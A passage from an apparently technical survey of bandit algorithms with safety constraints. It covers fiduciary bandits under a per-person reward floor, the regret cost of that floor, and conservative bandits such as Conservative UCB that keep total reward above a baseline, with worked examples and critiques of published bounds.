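4. The fourth arm could still pay more than 7. The learner offers a lottery with probability (7 − 6)/(7 − 5) = 0.5 on the fourth arm and 0.5 on the third, and repeats it until the draw picks the fourth. It pays 2.
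5. Everyone afterwards gets the third arm.

The plan gives such high odds to the fourth arm, which has the lowest mean, because that arm can be tried only with a partner. The second and third arms both have means above 6, so the learner can always return to them. The fourth arm goes untried only if two draws both select other arms, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, and the other two arms also fail to beat the default. Once the default has yielded 6, this plan finds a better arm with a probability of 95.2%, compared with 92.5% for a learner under the strict personal floor, which can try only the second and third arms.

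#### Why no other learner under the floor does better in the long run

To prove that FEE is asymptotically optimal, Bahar and colleagues take any learner that respects the personal floor and suppose that, as soon as it finds an arm better than the default, an oracle tells it which arm is best. This help can only raise the learner's total reward. The learner must still choose permitted lotteries until that moment, and everyone afterwards gets the maximum, so it faces the same planning problem that FEE has already solved. Even with the oracle, its average reward therefore cannot exceed the best plan's score. FEE gets that score from everyone who arrives after its first two phases, and those phases involve a limited number of people on average.

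### A simpler rule for arms that can be ranked

The algorithm's main practical weakness is its exponential run time. Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Individually Rational Recommender System under Stochastic Order*, avoid it in a common special case. They measure rewards relative to the default, so the default has reward 0, and they don't count it among the K arms. Each of the K arms is promising if its mean reward is above 0 and risky if it is below 0.

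Their result requires the risky arms, but not the promising ones, to be in stochastic order. A reward X stochastically dominates a reward Y if X is at least as likely as Y to reach any given level, that is, if Pr(X ≥ x) ≥ Pr(Y ≥ x) for every x. Arms whose rewards follow bell curves with the same spread and different means satisfy this requirement, and so do arms that all pay one of the same two amounts.

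The first phase then follows a short rule:

1. Take any untried promising arm.
2. Pair it with the untried risky arm that has the highest mean, at odds that make the lottery's mean exactly 0.
3. Draw an arm, try it, cross it off and start again.
4. If there are no risky arms left, try the remaining promising arms one at a time. Stop when there are no promising arms left.

The complete algorithm, IREGB, checks after the first phase whether any arm it has tried gives a reward above 0. If so, it uses the best one to offset the risk of trying the rest, with the same kind of repeated lottery as FEE. If not, everyone gets the default.

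Finding the order only requires sorting the arms by mean, so the run time is O(K log K), or a few hundred steps for 40 arms.

#### The four-Gaussian example

In the paper's example, four arms have rewards drawn from bell curves with means of 2, 1, −1 and −2 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner that first tries the two arms with positive means on their own may find that both rewards are below 0. It then has nothing to offset the expected loss from the other two arms, so it must stay with the default forever, even if one of those arms would have given a high reward. The rule instead starts with a lottery that picks the first arm with probability 1/3 and the third with probability 2/3, so the expected reward is 2/3 − 2/3 = 0.

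The learner can pick any promising arm in step 1 because of the Equivalence Lemma, which Bahar and colleagues prove. All rules that pair a promising arm with a risky one at these odds, for as long as both kinds remain, have the same probability of trying every arm before the promising ones run out. In the example this probability is 1/2, whichever arms the learner pairs first.

The pairing affects which arms go unexplored in the other half of cases. The table compares the paper's rule with one that takes the worst risky arm first.

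| Risky arms left untried after the first phase | Highest mean first | Lowest mean first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only the arm with mean −1 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Only the arm with mean −2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Both | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Taking the better risky arm first halves the chance of missing both, and if the learner misses only one, it is the one less likely to give a high reward. The lemma holds without any stochastic order, but the proof that the rule is optimal uses one. That proof is harder than the table suggests, because trying the better risky arm first does not always leave the learner in a better position for the remaining arms.

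The example shows how the rule works better than why it is needed. Bahar and colleagues motivate the lottery with a scenario they call non-negligible, in which both promising arms pay less than 0 and both risky arms pay more than 0. Its probability is about one in 77,000. The lottery can make a long-run difference whenever the promising arms fail and at least one risky arm would have succeeded, but that happens in only about one in 1,600 runs. Lotteries matter much more when promising arms often disappoint, as in the three-arm example, where the second arm fails to beat the default 43% of the time.

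#### How fast it converges

Let OPT be the highest average reward that any learner under the personal floor can reach in the long run. If rewards are bounded and T is large enough, IREGB's average reward over T people is at least

(1 − K(1 + η·E[1/δ]) / T) · OPT

where η is the size of the most negative mean, and δ is the highest positive reward among the promising arms. The reasoning is the same as for FEE. An arm that pays δ lets the learner try a risky arm with a probability of at least δ/(δ + η), so each trial takes at most 1 + η/δ people on average. With four arms and whole-number rewards from −10 to 10, the loss is at most 44/T of OPT, or 4.4% with 1,000 people if that is enough for the bound to apply.

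However, the bound gives no rate for the four Gaussian arms. Their rewards are unbounded, and cutting off the tails would not help, because δ can be so close to 0 that the average of 1/δ is infinite. If the best arm so far beats the default by only 0.001, the learner can offer the arm with mean −2 to about one person in 2,000. IREGB still reaches OPT eventually, but a single trial could take a very long time. It also keeps exploring when too few people are left to benefit, and the paper leaves the question of when to stop for future work.

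#### When the ranking fails

Without a stochastic order, the arm with the highest mean may be the wrong one to take first. Suppose there is one promising arm with a mean of 2 and two risky arms. Arm A always pays −1. Arm B pays 10 with probability 1/5 and −5 otherwise, so its mean is −2. The rule takes A first because its mean is higher, although A can never beat the default. It then tries B in the first phase with probability only 1/3, compared with 1/2 if it had taken B first.

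Bahar and colleagues explain that three things make a risky arm worth trying early: a mean close to 0, which allows better odds; a good chance of beating the default, which opens up all the other arms; and a large reward if it does. A stochastic order puts the arms in the same sequence on all three. For other cases, they conjecture that the learner should take the risky arm with the highest value of

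Pr(X > 0) · E[highest reward among the untried arms | X > 0] / |μ|

where X is the risky arm's reward and μ its mean. This index is 0 for A and at least 1 for B, so it picks the right arm here. They have not proved that it always does. Without the conjecture, the learner can still find the best plan by checking every set of arms, in O(2^K K²) time.

### What the learner must know beforehand

Both algorithms assume that the learner knows the exact prior distribution of every arm, and the floor can fail if the learner's prior is wrong. In the three-arm example, suppose the learner believes the second arm's mean is 10 but it is actually 6. The lottery with odds of 0.6 and 0.4 then has a true mean of 5.6, well below the default's 8, even though the learner followed the rule exactly. The strict personal floor fails too, because the learner would recommend the second arm by itself. A fiduciary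 with no good data on its untried options cannot honestly give either guarantee.

The rewards must also be independent, so that one arm's result gives no information about the others. Investment funds can violate this condition. If the default fund pays 8 where the learner expected 15, the whole market may be doing badly, and the learner should probably lower its estimate for the second fund too. The algorithms keep that estimate at 10, so they would permit lotteries that are really below the floor.

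To adapt the condition to people who dislike risk, Bahar and colleagues suggest replacing each reward X in the floor with f(X), where f might, for example, count a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Their results on the best order for the first phase still hold as long as f agrees with the stochastic order. The learner would then need information about its clients' attitudes to risk, as well as each arm's likely rewards.

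Static rewards are the most restrictive assumption. The second phase works because an arm that has yielded 9 will yield 9 for everyone, so the learner knows exactly how much surplus it can use. In a drug trial, rewards are noisy, so the apparent surplus might not exist. In their first paper, Bahar and colleagues suggest extending the floor to noisy rewards either by applying it to the learner's updated beliefs after each result or by requiring it to hold with high probability. *Price of Fairness in Bandits* (2026) also balances a risky trial with a safe one when rewards are noisy, by pairing each exploratory choice with the safest arm known so far.

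## What the guarantee for each person costs

Lotteries let a fiduciary try arms that look worse than the default, but only while it has something better than the default to balance them with. Without that, it never tries those arms. The personal floor therefore adds regret while the learner explores cautiously, and keeps adding it if the learner never reaches the best arm.

Comparing the fiduciary with the best learner that also respects the floor reveals the temporary loss, but the permanent loss appears only when the fiduciary is compared with a learner that has no floor.

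### The temporary cost

Bahar and colleagues compare their algorithm, FEE, with the highest long-run average that any learner under the personal floor can reach. Over T rounds, FEE falls short of that average by O(KH²/T) per round, where K is the number of arms and H is the top reward. Its total loss is therefore O(KH²), which does not grow with T, because FEE explores for at most K(H + 1) people on average and none of them can lose more than H.

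In the example with three arms, whose rewards go up to 30, 20 and 10, this reasoning gives a bound of 3 × 31 × 30 = 2,790, but the actual expected loss is about 3.4. In 20 cases out of 31, the default's reward is more than 10, so exploration ends after the first person and causes no loss by this measure. In the other cases, exploration usually takes only a few people.

The bound is weaker than the paper's own definition of success requires. Bahar and colleagues call a learner asymptotically optimal if its average reward is within o(1/T) of the best possible, which means that the total loss must shrink to zero as T grows. A bound of O(KH²/T) shows only that the total loss stays below a constant. No learner under the floor could meet the stricter standard here if loss is measured against the long-run average of 17.27, because the first person must get the default, which has a mean of 15. The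 slip seems harmless, because they describe their definition as equivalent to sublinear regret, which requires only that the loss per round goes to zero, and FEE easily achieves that.

### The permanent cost

In the same example, a learner with no floor would average 17.53 in the long run, 0.26 more than FEE. Nearly all of this difference comes from cases where the default yields between 11 and 19. In those cases the floor rules out the second arm, which has a mean of 10 but might have yielded as much as 20. Over 10,000 people the difference adds up to about 2,600, nearly 800 times the temporary loss.

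A learner that tries every arm once gives the first three people an average of 10 each, which is 22.6 less in total than its long-run average would give them. FEE therefore has the higher expected total for the first 73 people. After that it falls further behind with each person, so its shortfall grows linearly with the number of people.

#### The worst case

Bahar and colleagues show how bad this can get with an example in which the default arm always gives a reward of 1. Each of the other K − 1 arms gives H with probability just under 1/H and 0 otherwise, so its mean reward is just under 1.

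Everyone's floor is 1. Every untried arm has a mean below 1 and the default never yields more than 1, so any lottery that includes an untried arm has a mean below 1. The fiduciary must therefore give everyone the default, and its average reward stays at 1 forever.

A learner with no floor tries the other arms until one of them pays H. If they all fail, which happens with a probability close to (1 − 1/H)^(K−1), it goes back to the default. Its long-run average is therefore close to

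H·[1 − (1 − 1/H)^(K−1)] + 1·(1 − 1/H)^(K−1) = H·[1 − (1 − 1/H)^K]

which is at least H(1 − e^(−K/H)). With K = H = 100, the chance that all 99 arms fail is about 37%, and the average is about 63.4.

| Over 10,000 rounds, with K = H = 100 | Expected total reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always using the best arm | 634,000 | 0 |
| Learner with no floor | 631,000 | 2,600 |
| Fiduciary under the personal floor | 10,000 | 624,000 |

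The fiduciary in this example loses nothing against the best learner subject to the floor, the standard used in the previous comparison, because every such learner must make the same choices.

If the top reward stays at 100, the ratio between the two averages is about 2 with two arms, 9.6 with ten and almost 100 with a thousand. The size of the jackpot relative to the default's reward matters more than the number of possible reward values. Bahar and colleagues write that learners under the floor do poorly when many different reward values are possible, but this example uses only three (0, 1 and H).

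The example also departs from their model, which assumes that every arm can yield every whole-number reward from 0 to H. Giving the missing values a tiny probability would fix this and barely change the result.

#### How little the floor protects in this case

Suppose each untried arm has a mean of exactly 0.99. Trying one lowers a person's expected reward by 0.01. If 99 people each tried a different arm, their combined expected reward would fall by less than 1, but everyone afterwards would gain about 62 on average. Lowering the floor by 1% would allow all of these trials.

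The floor looks less absurd when we consider risk as well as expected value. Each person who tries a new arm gives up a certain reward of 1 and has a 99% chance of getting nothing. If the certain reward is a treatment that reliably works, many patients would refuse that gamble even if the expected values were equal, and a fiduciary could reasonably refuse it for them. But the personal floor doesn't rule out such gambles. It prevents these trials only because the new arms' means are 1% below 1. If the means were 1.01, it would allow every trial, even though the chance of getting nothing would be almost the same.

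### How the four standards rank

A learner under the strict duty always gives the arm with the highest expected reward, which is at least the default's, so it also respects the strict personal floor. A learner under the strict personal floor also respects the personal floor, because a lottery over arms that each meet the floor must meet it too. Each relaxation gives the learner more choices and takes none away. The best long-run averages therefore always come in the same order:

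no constraint ≥ personal floor ≥ strict personal floor ≥ strict duty

For each of the three steps, Bahar and colleagues construct an example in which the average drops by a factor of order H. The table gives the long-run averages for these examples with K = H = 100, and for the three-arm example.

| Example | No constraint | Personal floor | Strict personal floor | Strict duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
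| Three arms paying up to 30, 20 and 10 | 17.53 | 17.27 | 17.26 | 17.24 |
| Default always pays 1 | 63.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Default usually pays 1; another arm always pays 2 | 63.8 | 63.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Default pays 0 or 2; another arm always pays 1 | 63.2 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 1.5 |

In the last three rows, all the remaining arms are long shots that pay 100 with probability just under 1/100 and otherwise nothing.

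#### Where a lottery makes the difference

In the third row, the default gives a reward of 100 with probability just over 1/99 and a reward of 1 otherwise. Its mean reward is just above 2, so it looks slightly better than the arm that always gives 2.

Suppose the default pays 1, as it usually does. The strict personal floor allows the arm that pays 2 but none of the long shots, because their means are just below 1. The learner therefore ends up with the arm that pays 2. Under the personal floor, the learner can combine a long shot with that arm in a lottery. The long shot's mean is so close to 1 that a very small chance of getting the arm that pays 2 raises the lottery's mean to the floor, so almost everyone in the lottery tries a long shot. The learner eventually tries as many long shots as it needs to and does as well as a learner with no constraint.

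The personal floor's average is about 21 times the strict personal floor's. Bahar and colleagues give a general lower bound for this ratio of

(H + 2)/3 · (1 − e^(−(K−2)/H))

Their formula for the personal floor's average leaves out the probability that the default gives a reward of 1, which is about 98/99 here. The table includes this probability, but the correction is small and the ratio is still of order H.

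Lotteries help most in this case, much more than in the three-arm example, where they raise the long-run average by only 0.02.

#### Where the strict duty loses most

In the last row, the default pays 2 slightly more than half the time and otherwise pays 0. If it pays 2, all three duties keep everyone on it. If it pays 0, the floor drops to 0 and both personal floors allow every arm. The learner can then look for a jackpot and averages about 63.

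Under the strict duty, the learner instead moves to the arm that always pays 1, because that looks slightly better than a long shot. Having found an arm worth 1, it has no reason to try anything with a lower mean, so it stays there. Its overall average is 1.5, the midpoint of 2 and 1. The strict personal floor does about 22 times as well, and in general the ratio can be at least

H/3 · (1 − e^(−(K−2)/H))

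#### The losses do not multiply

When rewards are whole numbers, the best unconstrained average is at most H times the strict duty's. The three steps together therefore reduce the average by at most a factor of H, even though each can reduce it by a factor of order H on its own.

To see why, suppose every arm tried so far has yielded 0. An untried arm then has a higher expected reward, so even the greedy learner keeps trying new arms until one yields at least 1, unless every arm yields 0. An unconstrained learner can get at most H in the same situation. A problem that causes a very large loss at one step must therefore cause only a small loss at the others, as in the table.

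### A milder case

Bahar and colleagues also consider a case that, like most problems, is not built to be difficult. Each arm's reward is equally likely to be any value from 0 to H, except that the default is very slightly more likely to yield H, which makes it look best.

The default's reward is above H/2 about half the time. The floor then rules out every other arm, since they all have a mean of H/2, and everyone gets the default, which averages 3H/4 in these cases. Otherwise, the learner can try every arm.

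With a very large number of arms, some arm almost certainly pays close to H. An unconstrained learner then averages about H, while a learner under the floor averages

½ · 3H/4 + ½ · H = 7H/8

so the ratio is 8/7. Bahar and colleagues prove that it is never higher than this, apart from an error that vanishes with the default's extra chance.

For two arms their bound is 16/15, but the true ratio is lower. When the default's reward is H/2 or less, their proof includes only the other arm's reward and leaves out the possibility that the default is still better. Including that possibility raises the average reward under the floor to 31H/48, compared with 2H/3 without the floor. For large H, the ratio is therefore 32/31, so the average reward is about 3% higher without the floor, rather than 6.7% higher.

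A ratio near 1 still means linear regret. With rewards up to 100 and very many arms, the floor reduces reward by about 12.5 per round, or 125,000 over 10,000 rounds. With two arms, the reduction is about 2.1 per round.

### What makes the floor expensive

The permanent loss per round is roughly the probability that the default's reward blocks further trials, multiplied by the average amount by which the best blocked arm would have beaten the default. In the uniform case with many arms, this is ½ × H/4. In the three-arm example, it is 20/31 × 0.39, plus a little for cases where the default's reward is between 6 and 10. In the worst case, the default always blocks every trial, and the best blocked arm would have beaten it by an average of 62.

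A default that often turns out badly helps the fiduciary learn, because it lowers the minimum guaranteed to each person. Suppose the default in the worst case has an equal chance of being 0 or 2 instead of a certain 1, plus a tiny amount so that it still looks best. Its mean hardly changes, but the fiduciary's long-run average rises from 1 to about 32, because half the time the default turns out to be low and the fiduciary is free to try everything.

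Long shots make the loss from the floor large because they combine a low mean with a large possible reward. If the default always gives 1 and the other arms give 0, 1 or 2, with means just below 1, the floor still blocks every trial of the other arms. But the unconstrained learner can average at most 2, so the floor reduces the possible reward by at most half.

This is awkward for real fiduciaries, because their default is often an established treatment or an index fund whose average result is well known. The untried options may include experimental drugs or start-ups that mostly fail and occasionally do extremely well.

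A predictable default is much less of a problem if another arm looks better beforehand. *Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2020) studies a safe arm that always pays 0, which some of the other arms are expected to beat. In its version of the example with four Gaussian arms, the floor lowers the average reward by only about 0.00006 per round, out of a possible 2.2, because the two promising arms rarely both turn out badly. In *Fiduciary Bandits*, by contrast, the default is defined as the arm with the highest prior mean, so no untried arm can look better until the default pays less than expected.

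Differences in people's defaults also reduce the reward lost to the guarantee. Bahar and colleagues note in passing that such differences can only increase total reward, because the learner can then explore more arms. In the worst case above, a person who would have chosen one of the long shots anyway could try it without falling below their own floor. If its reward turned out to be 100, the learner could give that arm to everyone from then on.

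### Noisy rewards

All of these results assume static rewards. Both papers by Bahar and colleagues leave noisy rewards for future work, and neither gives a regret bound for a learner that updates its beliefs after each noisy reward and then applies the personal floor to those beliefs.

Regret can still be linear when rewards are noisy, and showing this requires no new proof. Suppose the learner knows that the default arm's mean is 1 and believes that every other arm's mean is slightly lower. It is not allowed to try any of the other arms even once, so noise in their rewards makes no difference.

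The positive result is harder to extend to noisy rewards, because FEE depends on knowing the surplus exactly, and noisy rewards provide only an estimate. The total loss also can't be expected to stay below a constant in general, because with noisy rewards even an unconstrained learner's regret grows with log T.

Noise could make exploration easier in one respect. If the default's mean is uncertain, a run of bad results can push the learner's estimate of it below another arm's mean, even when the default is good. The floor would then allow a trial that it would have blocked if one result had revealed the default's reward exactly. These opportunities come mostly early, before the estimate settles, and a single noisy trial may teach the learner little.

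Later work has not closed this gap. Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026), in *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, still assume static rewards, though they say that their definitions extend to noisy ones. In one of their examples, a similar obstacle arises without any fiduciary duty. One arm's reward is uniform between 0 and 1, and the other pays 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. Each person has a 50% chance of privately seeing all the earlier results. If the first arm pays more than 0.4, anyone who has seen this will refuse the second. The learner cannot tell who has seen it, so it cannot recommend the second arm in a way that everyone would accept, and regret is linear.

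A personal floor would block the second arm in the same cases, adding 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.072 to the regret per round. Chakarov and colleagues show that their learner can avoid linear regret by sending people other kinds of messages instead of plain recommendations, but that would not help a fiduciary, because the personal floor depends on the learner's own information.

The closest results for noisy rewards use a different kind of floor. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, give each arm an unknown cost as well as an unknown reward and require the average cost of each round's lottery to stay below a threshold τ. The learner starts with one safe arm, whose reward r₀ and cost c₀ it knows. Their algorithm's regret against the best permitted policy is of order

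(1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀) · √(KT)

up to logarithmic factors. If one defines cost as 1 minus reward, the threshold becomes a floor on reward. A floor exactly at the default's level would then make τ equal to c₀, and the bound would be infinite. The theorem therefore needs some slack, and the personal floor has none.

These floors also apply to the arms' true means, whereas the personal floor applies to the learner's beliefs. The best arm's true mean is never below the default's, so a floor on true means can never rule it out permanently. For example, *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) measures regret against the best safe action, which is the best action overall when safety means earning at least a fraction 1 − α of the baseline's reward. Sublinear regret then means that the learner's average reward approaches the best arm's. Under the personal floor, the learner might never be permitted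 to try the best arm.

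## A guarantee on the total: exploring from earned surplus

The personal floor can keep a learner from ever trying the best arm, because it protects each person separately and allows no expected loss. A steward, such as the manager of a company or an endowment, is more often responsible for the running total, and may take a loss today if earlier gains cover it.

The total floor expresses this duty. Wu and colleagues write it as

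μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α)·μ0·t for every round t

The left-hand side adds up the true means of the chosen arms, so unlucky rewards alone do not breach the floor. Because the floor applies to the total, it does not limit how much any one person loses.

### The budget

The budget is the amount by which the learner is above the floor:

Z_t = μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_t) − (1 − α)·μ0·t

Wu and colleagues' simulations use a default with a mean of 0.5, one better arm with a mean of 0.6 and three worse arms with means of 0.4. With 10% slack, the floor rises by 0.45 per round, so each use of the default adds 0.05 to the budget, each use of the better arm adds 0.15, and each use of a worse arm subtracts 0.05. One trial of an arm that always failed would subtract 0.45, which is as much as nine default rounds add.

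In general, each round of the default adds αμ0 to the surplus. If this is positive, the learner eventually has enough surplus to try any arm again, so the total floor never permanently rules out an arm. The added regret depends on how many rounds the learner takes to build that surplus. From here on, K counts only the arms other than the default.

### Saving first and exploring later

The simplest plan, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, is to play the default until the budget covers UCB's worst-case loss, and then explore freely. Except with a small probability δ, a version of UCB loses at most R over all T rounds, where R is of order √(KT · ln(ln T/δ)). After R/(αμ0) default rounds the budget is R, so UCB can then explore without using it up, except with probability δ.

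Each of those default rounds loses Δ0, the default's gap, so the plan adds Δ0·R/(αμ0) to UCB's own regret. If the default is far below the best arm, this multiplies the regret by about 1/(αμ0), which is 20 in the example. The example's gap is only 0.1, so the factor would be 3, but the learner would not finish saving within the example's 10,000 rounds. With δ = 1/T and constants left out, R is about 680 for 10,000 rounds, and saving that much would take 13,500 rounds.

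### Conservative UCB

Wu and colleagues' main algorithm, Conservative UCB, alternates between saving and exploring. In each round t it does the following:

1. For each arm, it takes the average reward so far and adds and subtracts a margin of √(L/n), where n is the number of trials. L is a logarithmic factor, large enough that all the margins hold in every round with probability at least 1 − δ. A lower end below 0 becomes 0. For the default, both ends are μ0, which the learner knows.
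2. It finds the arm with the highest upper end, as UCB would.
3. It works out the lowest plausible budget if it picks that arm. To do this, it adds up the current lower ends of all the arms it has picked so far, counting an arm once per trial, adds the lower end of the new choice and subtracts (1 − α)μ0t.
4. If the result is at least 0, it picks the arm. Otherwise it picks the default.

The confidence interval for an untried arm has a lower end of 0, so in the example the learner uses the default nine times, tries another arm in round 10 and then starts building up surplus again. At first it explores in one round out of ten, like an A/B test on 10% of a website's traffic. Wu and colleagues describe such tests as standard practice.

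Unlike the A/B test, Conservative UCB explores faster as results come in. If the better arm's average is 0.6, the lower end of its confidence interval rises above 0 after about 48 trials, and all its past trials then start to count towards the budget. With the four arms taking turns, this happens after about 1,900 rounds. Once the arm has had nearly 800 trials, the lower end is above 0.45. From then on, each use of the arm adds to the budget, and the learner rarely needs the default.

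### Counting the default rounds

The floor adds regret of Δ0 for each default round, so the proof only has to bound the number of default rounds. We assume that all the margins hold.

1. UCB's usual argument still applies to the other arms, so the learner picks a worse arm i at most 4L/Δ(i)² + 1 times.
2. Consider the last round in which the learner used the default. Its lowest plausible budget was below 0, so its savings of αμ0 per earlier default round were less than the apparent cost of the other arms, plus at most 1.
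3. The apparent cost of an arm with n trials is at most n·((1 − α)μ0 − μ(i)) + 2√(Ln). The first part is the arm's true shortfall below the floor. The second allows for uncertainty, because the average may be one margin below the true mean and the lower end is another margin below the average.
4. If the arm's mean is below the floor, step 1 limits n and therefore the cost. If its mean is above the floor, the first part is negative and eventually outweighs the second, so the cost again has a maximum. In both cases it is at most 8L/max{Δ(i), Δ0 − Δ(i)} + 2.
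5. The larger of Δ(i) and Δ0 − Δ(i) is at least Δ0/2, so each arm's apparent cost is at most 16L/Δ0 + 2. Dividing the total by αμ0 limits the number of default rounds to roughly 16KL/(αμ0Δ0).

Multiplying by Δ0 gives a penalty of order KL/(αμ0). The gap Δ0 cancels because a worse default loses more per round, but the learner needs fewer trials to find something better. Total regret is of order √(KTL) + KL/(αμ0), so the floor adds a penalty that grows with T only through the logarithmic factor L.

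Step 3 of the published proof uses √(Ln), but the algorithm's definitions appear to require 2√(Ln). Correcting this changes a constant in the theorem from 6 to 8 and leaves the order unchanged.

The floor can still fail with probability δ. Wu and colleagues show that the learner can instead guarantee it on average over possible runs by setting δ = 1/T and tightening the slack, from 10% to 9.991% in the example.

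### Why no algorithm can avoid the penalty

Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For every algorithm that respects the floor, there is some problem on which its expected regret is at least

max{ K/(51.5·αμ0), √(KT)/7.2 }

To see where the first term comes from, suppose the default is the best arm and all K others are worse by Δ. The learner must still test each one to rule out that it is better by Δ. Each test takes at least 1/(4Δ²) trials and loses Δ per trial, so the tests together lose at least K/(4Δ). The floor allows a total loss of αμ0T, so if Δ is smaller than K/(4αμ0T), the learner cannot complete all the tests within that limit. Some arm then gets too few trials, and if that arm is in fact better than the default by Δ, the learner loses Δ in most rounds, which can total about K/(4αμ0) over T rounds.

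This lower bound has the same form as Conservative UCB's penalty, so on the hardest problems a better algorithm could reduce the penalty by at most a logarithmic factor. The argument uses only the total after the last round, so the same bound applies whether a steward answers for the total throughout or only at the end.

However, the bound is the larger of two terms, and the second also applies to an unconstrained learner. In the example, with 10% slack, the first term is 1.6 and the second is 28, so the theorem doesn't show that the floor adds to the regret any learner would have. The first term is larger only if the slack is below about 0.6%.

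#### A sharper penalty and a better way to save first

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, prove upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors, with a penalty of order

K/(αμ0) · Δ0/(αμ0 + Δ0)

The second factor is small when the default is nearly the best arm, because saving then adds little regret. It is 2/3 in the example and would be 1/6 if the default's gap were 0.01. According to Yang and colleagues, the older lower bound requires this factor to be at least 0.9, which means the default's gap must be at least nine times αμ0.

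They also show that saving first need not multiply the regret. BudgetFirst saves enough to cover UCB's regret over all T rounds, but regret is a loss compared with the best arm, and the best arm is well above the floor. Suppose that exploring for t rounds has a regret of at most C√t. In those rounds, the best arm would have earned (αμ0 + Δ0)t more than the floor requires. The learner can therefore be below the floor by at most

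C√t − (αμ0 + Δ0)·t

This rises at first and then falls, because a learner that has found good arms earns more than the floor requires. Its maximum is C²/(4(αμ0 + Δ0)), however large T is. With the same regret bound as before, the maximum in the example is 76, reached after about 510 rounds of exploration. Earning a surplus of 76 takes about 1,500 default rounds instead of 13,500.

However, the learner must know Δ0 beforehand, and therefore how good the best arm is. For a learner that doesn't know this, Yang and colleagues give a general version of Conservative UCB's test. It can add a total floor to any algorithm that has regret of order √T and suitable lower confidence bounds, including algorithms for reinforcement learning, where a choice also affects later situations. The order of the penalty stays the same.

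### Unknown defaults and hostile rewards

If the default is a website that has run for years, it is reasonable to assume that the learner knows μ0. If the learner doesn't know it, Conservative UCB puts a margin around its estimate of μ0, as it does for any other arm. The default's mean affects both the learner's total reward and the floor, and these effects partly cancel. If the learner has used the default in at least a fraction 1 − α of all rounds, it is above the floor whatever μ0 is. Otherwise it uses the upper end of the default's range to calculate how much reward it still needs to meet the floor. In Wu and colleagues' theorem for unknown μ0, the constant 6 becomes 7 and the order of the regret is unchanged.

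The proved penalty is much larger in the adversarial version of the problem, where rewards do not come from fixed distributions. An opponent who knows the algorithm but cannot predict the learner's random choices sets the rewards of every arm except the default. The learner runs a standard algorithm for adversarial rewards whenever it would stay above the floor even if the next reward were 0, and otherwise uses the default.

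Wu and colleagues prove that this method's penalty is at most of order KL²/(αμ0)², so the factor of 20 in the example becomes 400. They find a time after which the learner never needs the default again, then assume it loses up to 1 in every earlier round. With the example's numbers, this part of the bound is more than 90 million, which is useless for 10,000 rounds. They leave open whether the floor necessarily adds more regret when rewards are adversarial, or whether a better algorithm or a tighter proof would reduce the penalty.

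### What the bound and the simulations show

For fixed distributions and a known default, Wu and colleagues' full bound on regret is

Σ (4L/Δ(i) + Δ(i)) + 2(K + 1)Δ0/(αμ0) + 6L/(αμ0) · Σ Δ0/max{Δ(i), Δ0 − Δ(i)}

where the first sum covers the worse arms other than the default and the second covers all K arms. For 10,000 rounds with 10% slack and δ = 1/T, L is about 18. The three parts are then about 1,085, 20 and 5,425, which add up to roughly 6,500. With the corrected constant, the total is about 8,300.

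A learner that never explored would lose 0.1 per round, or 1,000 in all. The first part of the theorem's bound, which does not depend on the floor, is already above 1,000. At this horizon, the theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer Conservative UCB to never exploring, and more slack would not help. Even with the published constant, the bound falls below the loss from never exploring only at about 74,000 rounds.

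The evidence for shorter horizons comes from simulations. Wu and colleagues ran the algorithms on these five arms for 10,000 rounds, varied the slack from 0 to 1 and averaged about 4,000 runs for each data point. Conservative UCB did worse relative to UCB as the slack got smaller. In a second experiment with 10% slack, its average regret per round came close to UCB's as the horizon grew. Not knowing the default's mean made little difference.

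They also tested Unbalanced MOSS, an earlier algorithm by Lattimore designed to meet the floor only at the end. It had very low regret, but it fell below the floor in the early rounds. Enforcing the floor throughout therefore increases regret in practice, even though the worst-case bounds are of the same order. All these results come from one set of arms, with a default fairly close to the best.

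### Most of the cost comes from uncertainty about the budget

*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) tests how much of Conservative UCB's extra regret comes from the floor. In simulations, an "oracle" version that checks the floor using the arms' true means had almost the same regret as ordinary UCB, whereas the real Conservative UCB had much more. The extra regret in this test arose mainly because the learner underestimated its budget and kept building it up when it already had enough to explore.

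Garcelon and colleagues made two changes to reduce this waste. The first changes how the budget is estimated. Conservative UCB subtracts a separate margin for each arm, so if four arms have had 100 trials each, the margins add up to 4 × √(100L) = 40√L. Garcelon and colleagues instead add up the rewards the learner actually received and subtract a single margin from the total. For 400 rewards and the same logarithmic factor, that margin is 20√L.

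The second change affects what happens when UCB's choice is too risky. Conservative UCB then plays the default, which gives no information about the other arms. The new algorithm instead picks the arm with the highest upper confidence bound among those safe enough to play, provided that this bound is above the default's mean. Wu and colleagues had suggested picking the arm with the highest lower confidence bound, but that reduced regret much less in the simulations.

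The test used 70 random problems with ten arms, 5% slack and a million rounds, and the default was always the fourth-best arm. Garcelon and colleagues report results for the problem where their algorithm had the smallest advantage. On that problem, the new estimate alone reduced regret by 43%, the new choice rule alone by 12%, and the two together by more than 51%. They could not prove a better order of regret, so the evidence for these changes is mainly experimental.

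#### When someone checks the total only occasionally

A steward may have to report the total only every quarter. Garcelon and colleagues adapt their algorithm to a floor that applies only at regular checkpoints. Before each trial, the learner calculates whether using the default until the next checkpoint could bring the total back above the floor. If the checkpoints are far enough apart, the penalty disappears from the regret bound. But if a check could come at any time, the learner has to stay above the floor in every round.

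### When people differ

In many applications the best arm depends on the person, and the default policy already treats people differently. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extends the total floor to this case. It uses the linear model with unknown weights described earlier, except that each pairing of a person and an option has its own d numbers.

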